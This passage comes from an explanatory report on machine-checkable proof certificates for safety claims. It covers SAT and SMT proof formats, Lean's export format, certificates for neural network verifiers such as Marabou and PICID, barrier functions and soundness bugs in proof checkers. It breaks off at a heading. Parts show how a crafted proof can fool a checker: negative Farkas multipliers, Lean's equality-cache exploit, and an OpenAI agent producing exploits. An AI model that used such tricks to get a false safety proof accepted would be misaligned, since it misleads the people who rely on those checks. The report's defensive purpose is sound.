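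*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) measured how much storage and computing time hints required on the same problem. A reconstructed proof took up 175 terabytes without hints and 389 terabytes with them, in the GRIT format. Adding the hints took 871 CPU days, and the check took 2,608 more, several times as long as Heule and colleagues had needed for DRAT. The checker was slow because its code, including most of its data structures, was generated from a proof assistant. But it never used more than 67 megabytes of memory, while the program that added the hints needed up to 1.59 gigabytes.

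A certificate also has to remain available. *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (Szeider, 2026) reports that the link to the 68-gigabyte archive was dead as of August 2026.

Another approach is to check a certificate as it is produced, without storing it. Heule and Scheucher proved in *Happy Ending* (2024) that among any 30 points in the plane, no three on a line, six form a convex hexagon with no other point inside. The solver CaDiCaL sent its LRAT proof to a checker while it was still solving. Szeider repeated the computation with a different checker, which processed 174 terabytes of certificates from 312,418 cases without saving any.

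Szeider's checker also needs little memory. Checking one 491-gigabyte certificate at first required 23 gigabytes of memory. Clearing the records of deleted clauses reduced this to 3.67 gigabytes, because no more than 0.2% of the added clauses were in use at any one time.

Streaming gives good assurance to whoever runs the solver but leaves no certificate to send to others. A sceptical recipient has to solve the problem again, and Szeider estimates that checking adds about a fifth to the computation.

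Making the proofs shorter may be more promising. Bryant, Battleman and Heule (2026), in *Apply All, Prove Once*, point out that SAT proofs have no structure above the level of single clauses. They often repeat the same pattern of reasoning with different variables, sometimes over hundreds of millions of steps. The new DRATL format allows such a pattern to be proved once as a lemma and then referred back to, as a mathematician would do. A converter turns the DRATL proof into ordinary DRAT, so recipients can keep their existing checkers, and the converted proof still proves each lemma only once.

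Reusing proved results can greatly reduce the number of direct proofs needed. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) determined which of 4,694 algebraic laws imply which others. Of the 8,178,279 true implications it found, only 10,657 needed direct proofs. The rest followed by combining implications or by swapping the operation's left and right inputs.

### Proofs about numbers and functions

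SAT solvers handle only true-or-false variables. Claims about software usually also involve numbers, arrays or functions, so people use SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, which combine a SAT solver with procedures for each kind of object.

A certificate from such a solver has to justify much more. According to *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, the solver rewrites the formula before it starts, names objects that are only stated to exist, and chooses instances of general statements. It also adds facts that depend on what the symbols mean, for example, that a number cannot be both positive and negative.

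A small example in the paper's own certificate format shows the extra work. Suppose that *a* equals *b*, that *a* has some property *p*, and that *b* does not have it. The contradiction is obvious, but the certificate takes eight steps to prove it. Three restate the assumptions, and one records that if *a* equals *b*, then *p* holds for both or for neither. Three more translate "not" and "if and only if" into clauses. The last step derives the empty clause using a list of hints, as in LRAT.

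Some LRAT steps are no longer valid in this setting. LRAT lets a solver add a clause that does not follow from the formula if changing the value of one variable would repair any conflict. But if that variable stands for "*n* is greater than 0", changing its value may contradict "*n* equals 5". The format therefore excludes such steps.

A formula can also be ambiguous. Floating-point arithmetic has a value called "not a number", which can be stored as several bit patterns. A checker that assumed a single fixed pattern could accept claims that are false under one solver's interpretation of a conversion function.

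No SMT format is as widely accepted as DRAT and LRAT are for SAT. The main candidates handle these difficulties in different ways:

- Alethe started as the format of the veriT solver and resembles SMT-LIB, the standard input language for SMT solvers. A solver may combine several inferences into one step, and the checker has to work out the details. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* notes that the existing checker is itself unverified and skips some steps.
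- LFSC is a language for writing proof rules. The recipient uses one general checker and loads a file of rules for the logic in question. Some rules come with small programs that the checker runs to confirm that the rule applies. A new kind of reasoning then requires only new rules, not a new checker, but the recipient has to trust the rules and their programs.
- cvc5, a widely used solver, can write its proofs in Alethe, in LFSC or in a format of its own, the Cooperating Proof Calculus. Which of them is useful depends on the recipient's checker and the rules it covers.

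Combining proof formats takes work even within one solver. CVC4, a predecessor of cvc5, used LFSC for its proofs, but the SAT solver inside it could produce DRAT. *DRAT-based Bit-Vector Proofs in CVC4* (2019) explains that CVC4's developers had to find a way to express DRAT proofs in LFSC.

Solvers also change faster than proof formats, so there will often be steps that a solver can take but not justify. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, the AI agents modified the solver z3 to mark each such step as a "hole". A hole always fails the check, and the recipient rejects the certificate if the final contradiction depends on one. This is safer than letting the checker skip the step, though it means rejecting some correct answers.

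### Proof assistants that throw the proof away

Some proof assistants do not keep proofs, so they have none to send. This design goes back to Edinburgh LCF, announced in 1975. In LCF and its descendants, which include Isabelle and the HOL family, a theorem is a value of a protected data type that only the kernel can create. One kernel function might take the theorems "*p*" and "*q*" and return the theorem "*p* and *q*". The new theorem does not record how it was derived, but its existence shows that the kernel carried out a derivation.

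In *50 years of proof assistants* (2025), Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, quotes the original LCF manual on the advantage of LCF's design: "This security releases us from the need to preserve whole proofs". At the time, large proofs could fill the computer's working memory.

However, this assurance lasts only while the program is running. An Isabelle user normally sends a script of commands that will produce the theorem again. The recipient needs a compatible version of Isabelle and of every library the script uses. Many of the commands start a search, so a small change to the search procedure can break a correct proof. Isabelle and HOL Light (a member of the HOL family) can optionally record every kernel step, but this takes a lot of time and memory.

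Rocq and Lean keep a proof term for each theorem, but the term does not list every step. For 2 + 2 = 4, the term may record only that both sides give the same result, and the checker has to do the addition. In other proofs the calculation is much longer, and every checker has to carry it out by the same rules as the original system.

For very long calculations, users sometimes use native evaluation, which means running compiled code and trusting the output. Szeider compared two ways of turning a 63-megabyte LRAT certificate into a Lean theorem. An existing Lean command that repeats the certificate step by step inside the kernel ran out of memory. Szeider's tool, which runs an LRAT checker as compiled code, finished in 16 seconds. A separate checker outside Lean took 0.16 seconds, but it only reports that the certificate is valid, and that report cannot serve as a lemma in a larger proof.

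The theorem from Szeider's tool depends on an additional axiom, which states that the compiled code returned "true". Lean's kernel accepts this axiom without repeating the run. Someone who uses a different checker will find the axiom but no derivation behind it. Rocq also offers native evaluation but does not add an axiom, so the dependence on compiled code is harder to notice.

### Attempts at a common language

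One way to avoid incompatible proofs is to choose a single proof assistant and translate everything into it. The Equational Theories Project chose Lean, and contributors had to express every proof in it, whether the proof came from a person or an automated prover, so that Lean could check it. This works well for a project that can set its own rules, but competing AI developers and regulators may not agree on one system. Three other projects have tried to create a neutral language.

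OpenTheory, developed by Joe Hurd, is a proof format for the HOL family of theorem provers. It can be simple only because these provers all use nearly the same logic. An OpenTheory file is a list of commands for a simple machine with a stack. The command `refl`, for example, takes a term *t* off the stack and replaces it with the theorem *t* = *t*. Other commands apply the remaining rules of the logic, introduce definitions or declare assumptions. Any program that implements these commands can rebuild the theorems. Hurd used the format to extract a standard library from HOL Light, and several other systems, including Isabelle/HOL, can read OpenTheory files.

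Dedukti, developed mainly at the French research institute Inria, does not assume any particular logic. The user describes the logic by declaring its symbols and giving rules for rewriting expressions. One such rule turns the type of proofs of "*p* implies *q*" into the type of functions from proofs of *p* to proofs of *q*, which Dedukti can check a proof against. The recipient has to trust Dedukti's type checker and also the description of the logic, since a bad description could make the logic inconsistent.

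Researchers have used Dedukti to move real libraries between proof assistants. In one case, they exported an arithmetic library, including a proof of Fermat's little theorem, from Matita to several other systems. Frédéric Blanqui has translated HOL Light proofs into Rocq.

Dale Miller's foundational proof certificates standardise the checker and let producers keep their own proof formats. The producer supplies the proof together with a short program that defines its format. This program guides a fixed kernel for a basic logical calculus as the kernel constructs a detailed proof. At some steps the program selects the next rule to apply, and at others it only records information. An incorrect program may cause the kernel to fail, but it cannot make the kernel accept a false statement, because the kernel applies only its own rules. Miller and others have defined formats for several kinds of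 proof in this way.

These certificates can leave out details that the kernel can find by searching. This makes them shorter but drops the requirement that checking involve no search. A recipient would want to know in advance how much searching a certificate needs.

Translation between logics also has limits, because a proof may depend on something that the other logic lacks. For instance, HOL Light's logic assumes that every statement is either true or false, and Rocq's does not. A translated HOL Light proof is therefore valid in Rocq only with additional axioms, which some Rocq users reject. Translating from Rocq to HOL can be harder, because Rocq's types can express things that HOL's types cannot. The Matita library could be exported because its proofs did not need the more powerful features of Matita's logic.

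Definitions also cause problems. A translated library includes its own definition of the natural numbers, which the new system treats as unrelated to the one it already has. Blanqui had to prove by hand that HOL Light's basic types matched Rocq's before Rocq users could apply the translated theorems. Sometimes the definitions really are different. Lean defines division by zero to give zero, so "one divided by zero is zero" is a theorem there, while PVS, another proof assistant, does not permit the statement because it requires a proof that the divisor is not zero. A safety specification that contains a division could therefore change its meaning in translation without anyone making a logical mistake.

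Finally, the translated proof consists of low-level steps and is usually unreadable to people. This doesn't affect checking, but it is a problem for a recipient who hoped to learn why the system is safe.

### Lean's export format

Lean's export format serves a single logic and lets people check Lean proofs without using Lean. An export program writes out a theorem and everything it depends on, back to the basic definitions. For "*n* + 0 = *n* for every natural number *n*", this includes the definitions of the natural numbers, addition and equality, and any axioms the proof uses. Each name and expression in the file has a number, and later lines refer to it by that number, much as LRAT hints refer to clauses. The file therefore writes out a repeated expression only once. The checker reads the file from top to bottom and checks the type of each proof term.

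The format meets the requirement about definitions and axioms very well. The file contains no tactics or searches, but the checker still has to do the calculations that the proof term leaves out. The recipient can check that the proof is valid without trusting the export program, but should read the statement and definitions in the exported file rather than the producer's source text.

The main weakness of Lean's export format is that Lean keeps changing. The syntax is documented, but the meaning of a file depends on the rules of Lean's logic. Mario Carneiro's detailed 2019 description of that logic covers Lean 3. Lean 4 added built-in numbers and text, and a rule that a data structure equals the one rebuilt from its parts. A checker written for Lean 3 would reject proofs that use these features. A checker for Lean 4 also needs fast arithmetic for large numbers, or it will effectively never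 finish checking some proofs that Lean checks in a moment. The file syntax has also changed, from lines of short codes to JSON, a common data format.

Earlier versions of Lean used one shared axiom, `Lean.ofReduceBool`, for every native evaluation. Lean 4.30, the version Szeider used, adds a separate axiom for each evaluation, named after the theorem. A recipient who searched an exported file for the old name would miss the proof's dependence on compiled code. It is safer to accept only a short list of known axioms and reject all others.

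An export file stays valid when Lean changes, because its proofs are still correct under the rules of the version that produced it. The source text becomes unusable sooner, since it also depends on tactics and the names of library lemmas. A recipient who must rely on a proof for many years should therefore keep the export file, a description of its format, and the source code of a checker that can read it.

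## How is a neural network's safety claim turned into a certificate?

A certificate for a typical verified neural network needs only school algebra and a case analysis much like the ones in SAT proofs, even though the network computes with real numbers and SAT certificates deal with variables that are true or false. Each unit of such a network multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(*z*), which equals *z* when *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. A unit is active in the first case and inactive in the second. It computes a linear function in both cases, so the whole network is linear for any fixed choice of which units are active.

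### Verification queries

A verification query consists of a network, a region of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs. The verifier checks whether any input in the region produces a forbidden output. A common test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. One property is that a network must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The input region contains every combination of distance, angle and speed that fits this description, and the forbidden outputs are those in which "clear of conflict" gets the best score.

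A network with one input and two ReLU units is enough to show how the proofs work:

*f*(*x*) = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

This is the absolute value of *x*. The input region is all *x* from −1 to 1, and the forbidden outputs are 1.5 or more.

If the forbidden outputs started at 0.8 instead, a verifier could answer the query with *x* = 0.9. The recipient would run the network once on that input, get 0.9, and know that the property fails. With the threshold at 1.5, no input produces a forbidden output, and showing this requires a proof, as it does for an unsatisfiable SAT formula.

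In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) set out to provide evidence for a verifier's answer that no counterexample exists. They knew of no neural network verifier that did so at the time. They explain that this is harder than proving a network unsafe because verification queries are NP-complete, even for ReLU networks and simple ranges of inputs and outputs. A counterexample is therefore always short, but if every safe network also had a short proof, NP would equal coNP. Few computer scientists expect that, so some certificates will probably have to be very large.

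### A proof by hand

The example needs two cases. When *x* is at least 0, ReLU(*x*) is *x* and ReLU(−*x*) is 0, so *f* = *x*. Suppose that some input in this case gives a forbidden output. Then three constraints hold at once:

| Multiplier | Constraint | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *f* − *x* = 0 | the network, in this case |
| 1 | *x* ≤ 1 | the input region |
| 1 | −*f* ≤ −1.5 | the forbidden outputs |
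| Sum | 0 ≤ −0.5 | |

The sum is false, so no such input exists. When *x* is at most 0, the constraints are *f* + *x* = 0, −*x* ≤ 1 and −*f* ≤ −1.5, and they also add up to 0 ≤ −0.5. The two cases cover every input, so the network never produces a forbidden output.

The multipliers are the certificate for each case. Here they are all 1, but in a larger network they can be any numbers that make the variables cancel. By Farkas' lemma, a classical result about linear inequalities, suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. Only the producer needs that guarantee, because the recipient can check the certificate by multiplying, adding and looking at the result.

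The recipient's program must also check that no inequality has a negative multiplier, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses its direction. Equations can have negative multipliers. Suppose that a producer falsely claims that *f* never reaches 0.5. The last constraint becomes −*f* ≤ −0.5, and adding the constraints with multipliers of 1 gives 0 ≤ 0.5, which is not a contradiction. But if the producer sends three multipliers of −1 and the checker doesn't reverse the inequalities, the sum is 0 ≤ −0.5, and the checker would accept a proof that the absolute value of *x* stays below 0.5 for every *x* from −1 to 1.

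### Marabou's proof trees

Isac and colleagues added proofs of this kind to Marabou, the verifier that Komendantskaya's Vehicle language uses. Marabou first looks for a solution to the linear constraints alone, ignoring the ReLU functions. If there is none, the query has no counterexample. If it finds a solution that also fits the ReLU functions, that solution is a counterexample. Otherwise, it splits the query into two, one with a chosen ReLU unit active and one with it inactive, and repeats the process on each.

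In the example, let *p* be the output of the first unit and *q* the output of the second. Both lie between 0 and 1, so these ranges alone allow *f* = *p* + *q* to be as large as 2. Marabou therefore splits on the first unit. In the active case, *x* is at least 0 and *p* = *x*. The second unit's input, −*x*, is then at most 0, so *q* is 0.

This last step depends on how ReLU behaves, so adding up linear constraints cannot justify it. Marabou records it as a lemma made up of a proof of the bound on −*x* and the name of the rule that leads from that bound to *q*. The producer and the checker must agree in advance on the list of rules, and Marabou has eight for ReLU.

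The leaf of the tree then contains one multiplier for each equation. Here the equations are *f* − *p* − *q* = 0 and *p* − *x* = 0, and both multipliers are −1. The weighted sum is −*f* + *x* + *q*, which must equal 0. The checker computes the sum's largest possible value from the upper bound of each variable with a positive coefficient and the lower bound of each variable with a negative one. This maximum is −1.5 + 1 + 0 = −0.5, so the sum can never be 0. The producer doesn't have to send multipliers for the bounds, and the checker gets their signs right as long as it chooses the right bound each time.

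The complete certificate for the example is one split, two lemmas and two short lists of multipliers. To check a certificate of any size, the checker goes through the tree as follows:

1. It confirms that the root matches the query.
2. At each split, it confirms that the two branches are the active and inactive cases of a ReLU unit in the query.
3. For each lemma, it confirms that the proof establishes the first bound and that a permitted rule leads to the second.
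4. At each leaf, it computes the sum and confirms that its largest possible value is negative.

None of these steps requires searching or even division.

A verifier may tighten the bounds on its variables many thousands of times, and many of those bounds are not needed for the final contradiction. To produce the certificate, Isac and colleagues therefore keep only two lists of multipliers for each variable, one to justify its current lower bound and one to justify its upper bound. When Marabou finds a tighter bound, the new list replaces the old one.

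### The collision-avoidance experiment

Isac and colleagues tested the method on ACAS Xu, with four properties for each of the 45 networks. Marabou reported that 113 of the 180 queries had no counterexample. The proofs for these had over 1.46 million leaves in total, or about 13,000 per query. Splitting on all 300 of a network's ReLU units would have produced 2³⁰⁰ leaves per query.

Recording the proofs added 5.7% to Marabou's running time on average. Checking a proof took 66.5% less time on average than solving the query, a much smaller advantage than an LRAT proof offers.

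The checker rejected 77 leaves, and 97 of the 113 proofs passed completely. Marabou uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, so the sum at a leaf can be slightly wrong. Isac and colleagues gave the 77 rejected leaves to cvc5, which calculates exactly, and it confirmed in under 20 seconds each that none contained a counterexample. Marabou had therefore answered correctly despite the errors in its proofs. For the 16 queries with rejected leaves, the recipient would still have to trust cvc5 at those leaves or use it to generate proofs and insert them into the tree.

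Two limitations matter more to a recipient than the failed leaves:

- Marabou simplifies each query before it starts recording the proof. The tree therefore proves a statement about the simplified query, and nothing in the certificate links this to the original network. In Necula and Lee's protocol the recipient computes the statement from the program itself. Here the recipient would have to run Marabou's simplification code and add it to the trusted computing base.
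- Some of Marabou's methods for tightening bounds could not yet produce proofs, so Isac and colleagues switched them off. The 5.7% probably leaves out the cost of doing without them.

The paper gives no file sizes, but we can estimate them roughly. An ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden units and 5 outputs, so each leaf needs at least 305 multipliers. At 8 bytes per multiplier, 13,000 leaves take up about 32 megabytes uncompressed, not counting the lemmas. This is far smaller than the proof about Pythagorean triples, but the networks are also very small.

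### A checker written in Imandra

The original checker is written in C++ and, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out, is part of Marabou, so a recipient who uses it is still running the producer's software. The checker also uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding could affect the check as well as the proof. The paper argues that a checker should meet a higher standard than the verifier and ideally come with a proof of its own soundness.

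Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, rewrote the checker in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover. The code they prove things about is therefore the code that runs, apart from its translation into OCaml for speed. Imandra also calculates with exact numbers of any length. The new checker was about 150 times slower than the C++ version on ACAS Xu proofs, but took less than 40 minutes on every example they ran. It can also skip checking parts of the proof to save time, so a recipient needs to know whether it checked the whole proof.

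At that point they had proved only some basic facts of linear algebra. A year later, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, had proved the most important parts of the checker correct in Imandra:

- If the checker accepts a leaf, the linear constraints at that leaf have no solution.
- The active and inactive cases of a ReLU unit together cover every possibility.
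- All eight rules for lemmas are valid.

They proved only the direction of Farkas' lemma that soundness depends on, which is that suitable multipliers rule out a solution. If the other direction were false, some correct answers would have no certificate, but the checker would still not accept a wrong one. They showed only on paper that Marabou's multipliers can be converted to the form the new checker uses. The checker tests the converted multipliers anyway, so a mistake in the conversion would make it reject good proofs.

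They had not yet combined these results into a proof that whenever the checker accepts a whole tree, the query has no counterexample. That proof matters because even when each part is correct, the code that connects them can contain errors, for example in how it passes bounds from one branch to the next.

The Imandra checker was also very slow. On 90 queries about a robot navigation network, it took about 106 seconds on average, roughly 2,000 times as long as the C++ checker, which took about 0.05 seconds. Marabou needed only about 0.92 seconds to find the answers and write the proofs, so checking with Imandra took more than a hundred times as long as finding, though checking is supposed to be much easier. Desmartin and colleagues mostly blame data structures they chose for convenience in proofs, so a faster version may be possible. For now, recipients have to choose between a fast checker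 that nobody has proved correct and a slow one whose main parts have been proved correct.

### Smaller proofs and a standard format

A simple way to speed up checking is to send the checker a smaller proof. Marabou stores lemmas as soon as it finds them, and many turn out to be unnecessary. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts from the multipliers at a leaf and works out which bounds the sum uses. If a lemma supplied one of those bounds, the method keeps the lemma and examines its proof in the same way. It deletes all the other lemmas.

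They can also remove a lemma if the contradiction still holds without it. In the example, the lemma that *q* is 0 is necessary, because without it *q* could be as large as 1 and the sum as large as −1.5 + 1 + 1 = 0.5. But if the verifier had already proved that *q* is at most 0.4, the sum could not have exceeded −0.1, and the lemma would have been unnecessary. The best version of the method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and reduced checking time by 30% to 88%, depending on the benchmark. It added 7% to 20% to verification time.

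Marabou's proofs also used their own format, so only checkers written for Marabou could read them. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) combines Marabou with the SAT solver CaDiCaL and writes its proofs in Alethe, an SMT proof format. CaDiCaL decides which units to treat as active or inactive, and Marabou checks whether the resulting linear constraints have a solution. At the end, PICID merges CaDiCaL's LRAT proof and Marabou's multipliers into a single proof.

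The proofs also make the search faster. Suppose Marabou has fixed the states of ten units when it reaches a contradiction, but the multipliers show that only two of those states contributed to it. PICID then makes CaDiCaL exclude that combination of two states from the rest of the search. This rules out a quarter of all the ways to set the network's units, not just the branch Marabou was examining.

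Recipients can check PICID's proofs with Carcara, an existing Alethe checker that uses exact arithmetic. Carcara is not formally verified, but existing tools can translate Alethe proofs into Isabelle/HOL, and some of them into Rocq. More than 99% of PICID's proofs passed the check. In one case, PICID reported that a query had no counterexample when it did have one, and the proof showed which steps might have caused the error. Without a certificate, this would have looked like any other successful verification. PICID also uses Marabou's code for the simplification step, and the proof still doesn't cover that step.

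### Proofs for other kinds of verifier

Splitting on units becomes impractical for large networks if too many units can be either active or inactive. The fastest verifiers avoid most splits by using approximations that can only err on the safe side. For *x* between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(*x*) never rises above the straight line from 0 at *x* = −1 to 1 at *x* = 1. So *p* is at most (1 + *x*)/2, and by the same argument *q* is at most (1 − *x*)/2. Adding the two bounds gives *f* ≤ 1, which settles the example without any split.

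*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proposes a solver that certifies such bounds. Its checker uses exact fractions to test that no multiplier is negative, that the left-hand sides add up to exactly the quantity being bounded, and that the right-hand sides add up to no more than the claimed bound. In the example, both multipliers are 1, the left-hand sides add up to *p* + *q*, and the right-hand sides add up to 1. If the approximation is too loose, the solver splits the query into two cases and can later merge their certificates into a lemma about both. The recipient also needs to know that the straight lines lie above the ReLU functions, because the sum proves the bound only if the inequalities being added are true.

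Other verifiers simplify the network itself. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes a certificate with two parts. One proves that a smaller network has the required property, and the other proves that this guarantees the property for the original network.

CORA, a verification toolbox, merges units with similar ranges. In one example, three units have outputs in the ranges [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11], and the next unit multiplies them by 1, 1 and −5. Their combined contribution always lies between −0.55 and −0.45, so CORA deletes the three units and adds an unknown number from that range to the next unit's sum. The smaller network allows every output that the original can produce, and possibly some others. If none of these outputs is forbidden, the original network is safe.

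If the smaller network allows a forbidden output, the original may still be safe, and the verifier has to try again with a less drastic simplification. The method produces a proof only after an attempt succeeds, so it can use any fast verifier for the search. The checker receives both networks and confirms each merge. The method has not been implemented so far, and Elboher and colleagues do not report how much smaller the proofs would be.

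Another approach uses a programming language in which developers define a verifier's approximation rules and prove them sound. Each rule needs only one proof, and individual queries need no certificate. But the recipient then has to trust that the verifier applied the rules correctly.

### How large are the networks?

The ACAS Xu networks, with 300 ReLU units and about 13,000 weights each, are the largest with checked proofs in the experiments from 2022 to 2024. PICID has since outperformed another neural network verifier and an SMT solver, both of which also produce Alethe proofs, so the size limit has risen. But Isac and colleagues still describe verifiers with a formally verified checker as restricted to small networks.

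Verifiers that produce no proofs can handle much larger networks. Since 2022, the annual competition for neural network verifiers has included queries about VGG-16, and the best tools have answered some of them. VGG-16 is an image classifier with about 138 million weights, roughly 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network.

The number of weights exaggerates the difference, though. A query's difficulty depends mainly on how many units can be either active or inactive within the input region. The solved VGG-16 queries typically let only a few pixels vary, which leaves most units in a fixed state. An ACAS Xu query can cover a large part of the situations the network might face. Reporting that a tool verified a network with 138 million weights is therefore of little use without the size of the input region.

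Large language models have far too many weights for this kind of certificate, and they use operations that it can't handle because they are not piecewise linear, such as multiplying two computed values. It is also unclear how to describe a harmful answer as a region of outputs. For now, these certificates are realistic for small networks with a narrow task, such as controllers.

### Certificates for learned controllers

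A controller acts over and over, and each action changes the situation it faces next. A query about a single output cannot show that a vehicle will still be in its lane an hour later. For this, engineers use a barrier function *B*, which assigns a number to every state of the system and meets three conditions:

- *B* is at most 0 in every state where the system can start.
- *B* is greater than 0 in every unsafe state.
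- *B* never increases from one step to the next.

If a system meets these conditions, *B* starts at or below 0 and never rises above 0, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. The invariant here is that *B* is at most 0, and the conditions correspond to those for the invariant in Euclid's algorithm.

Suppose a vehicle starts within 1 metre of the centre of its lane, and that being 1.5 metres or more from the centre is unsafe. A neural network steers the vehicle so that each step halves its distance *x* from the centre. Then *B*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) − 1 is a barrier function, where *f* is the small network from before. *B* is at most 0 at every starting position, is at least 0.5 in every unsafe state, and never increases when *x* is halved.

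Engineers can find a barrier function by training a neural network on sample states, but the samples cannot show that the conditions hold everywhere. The engineers have to rule out a counterexample to each condition, and that means answering a verification query:

- Is there an *x* from −1 to 1 with *f*(*x*) > 1?
- Is there an unsafe *x* with *f*(*x*) ≤ 1?
- Is there an *x* with *f*(*x*/2) > *f*(*x*)?

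The first is almost the same as the query at the start, and the same multipliers work. For *x* ≥ 0 the constraints are *f* − *x* = 0, *x* ≤ 1 and −*f* < −1, and they add up to 0 < 0, which is impossible. Desmartin and colleagues' version of Farkas' lemma covers strict inequalities like the last constraint. If the verifier finds a counterexample instead, the engineers add it to the training data and try again.

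The barrier function becomes a proof certificate when the producer adds a proof for each of the three queries. Without these proofs, a recipient would have only the function's weights and would need to repeat the search for counterexamples.

The third query is usually the hardest. It contains the controller, a model of how the vehicle responds, and two copies of the barrier network, one for the state before the step and one for the state after it. If the vehicle's response is nonlinear, the verifier must also enclose it between linear bounds. The query is therefore much larger than one about the same controller's output alone.

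Before neural networks became popular for this purpose, engineers mostly used polynomials as barrier functions. Polynomials often have very short certificates. For instance, *x*² − 4*x* + 5 is always positive because it equals (*x* − 2)² + 1, which anyone can check by multiplying out. But polynomials are less flexible than neural networks, and a suitable one can be hard to find for a system controlled by a neural network.

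Real vehicles also face gusts of wind and other random disturbances, which can make it impossible to guarantee that *B* never increases. The probabilistic version requires this only on average:

- *B* is never negative.
- *B* is at most some small number γ at the start.
- *B* is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any state, the expected value of *B* after one step is no higher than its current value.

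A quantity that meets the last condition is called a supermartingale. The probability that the system ever reaches an unsafe state is then at most γ. If we stop each of many runs as soon as it becomes unsafe, the average of *B* over all the runs never rises above γ. *B* is at least 1 for every unsafe run and at least 0 for the rest, so the proportion of unsafe runs cannot exceed γ.

Suppose that at each step, the vehicle's distance from the centre doubles with probability 1/3 and halves with probability 2/3. The distance stays the same on average, because 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1. If the vehicle starts 1 millimetre from the centre and 1 metre is unsafe, *B* can be the distance in metres. This gives γ = 0.001, so the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1 in 1,000. The exact probability is 1 in 1,024, so the bound is close here, but it can be far too pessimistic in other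 cases.

If the expected value of *B* can rise by up to *c* per step, the probability of failure within *T* steps is still bounded, but the bound grows with time and equals γ + *cT*. With γ = 0.001 and *c* = 0.00001, the bound is 1.1% over 1,000 steps. Over 100,000 steps it exceeds 100% and is useless.

The condition on the expected value can also be checked with a verification query. In the example, the verifier searches for an *x* that makes 1/3 × *B*(2*x*) + 2/3 × *B*(*x*/2) greater than *B*(*x*). This requires three copies of the barrier network, and more if the disturbance has more possible outcomes. If the disturbance can take any value in a range, the verifier can divide the range into small intervals and use an upper bound on *B* in each.

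Bounds of this kind would satisfy level 9 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale of verifiers. But a bound is only as reliable as the query answers behind it. Komendantskaya warns that the newer solvers that give probabilistic guarantees do not yet produce proofs that others can check.

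## How often do proof checkers accept false proofs?

Proof checkers almost never seem to accept a false proof when people are trying to prove something true, but someone can build a file that fools the checker. Between 22 July and 14 September 2026, Lean's developers published five releases that fixed ways of making Lean accept false statements. People using AI models had found several of these flaws.

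A soundness bug lets a checker accept a false statement. Bolan and colleagues explain that exploiting such a bug can produce an accepted proof of False, a proposition that is false by definition. Since anything follows from a contradiction, one such proof is enough to "prove" any theorem, including the claim that a dangerous system is safe.

Bolan and colleagues call these bugs rare, and for a long time Lean's history supported that. According to *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024), nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel during its entire release history. But Carneiro also mentions "periodic news of unsoundnesses" in Coq, now Rocq, and *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on Lawrence Paulson's blog Machine Logic, says that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

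A proof checker can accept a false proof for four reasons. The logic may be inconsistent, the kernel may apply the logic wrongly, the front end may report success for a proof that the kernel never accepted, or native evaluation may return a wrong result.

### The logic

If a logic is inconsistent, even a perfect checker for it will accept proofs of false statements. The classic example is Per Martin-Löf's first type theory, from 1971, which had a type of all types that contained itself. Jean-Yves Girard showed that this leads to a contradiction, and Martin-Löf removed the type from his later theories. Lean avoids the problem by using an infinite sequence of types of types, each of which belongs to the next.

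Nobody has found a contradiction in Lean's logic. Carneiro proved in 2019 that the logic of Lean 3 is consistent if standard set theory remains consistent when certain very large infinite sets are added to it. That proof does not directly apply to Lean 4, which has additional features. Carneiro also reports an error in the same work's proof that every expression has essentially only one type, and he now treats that claim as a conjecture. The consistency proof does not depend on the claim, but proving that a checker implements the logic correctly requires it.

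The 2026 bugs were of a different kind. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, described one of them as "an implementation bug, not a hole in Lean's meta-theory", as quoted in skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

Safety claims also need less from the logic than most theorems do. Kang and Kim point out that a Π1 statement, such as "this program never reaches an unsafe state", is true if a consistent theory proves it. Suppose a consistent theory proved this statement but the program could reach an unsafe state. Some finite run would reach that state, and tracing the run step by step would give a proof in the theory that the program reaches it. The theory would then prove both the statement and its negation, which a consistent theory cannot do.

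### The kernel

The bug in Lean's equality cache shows how subtle a kernel fault can be. When someone defines a data type, such as lists, the kernel generates a "recursor", the rule behind induction and recursive functions on that type. A recursor has a type, which specifies its inputs and output, and rules for computing its result. If the type and the rules disagree, the logic becomes unsound.

While checking definitions and proofs, the kernel often has to decide by computation whether two expressions are equal. Its test never accepts unequal expressions as equal, but it can miss an equality. For example, it might find that A equals B and that B equals C, yet fail to find that A equals C. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had found equal. After checking the first two pairs, it would therefore accept A and C as equal, although it would have rejected them without those earlier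 checks.

That positive result was correct, but the kernel could return different results for the same query at different times. A specially crafted input exploited this to obtain a recursor whose type and computation rule did not match. The kernel did not catch the mismatch because it installed its own recursors without checking them.

Lean 4.33.1 fixed the problem in two ways. The new cache stores results only for the exact pairs of expressions tested, so earlier tests no longer affect later ones. The kernel also checks the type of every recursor it generates and confirms that each computation rule gives a result of the right type. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found the bug with the company's internal models and reported it. An OpenAI agent then produced two different exploits for it.

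### The front end

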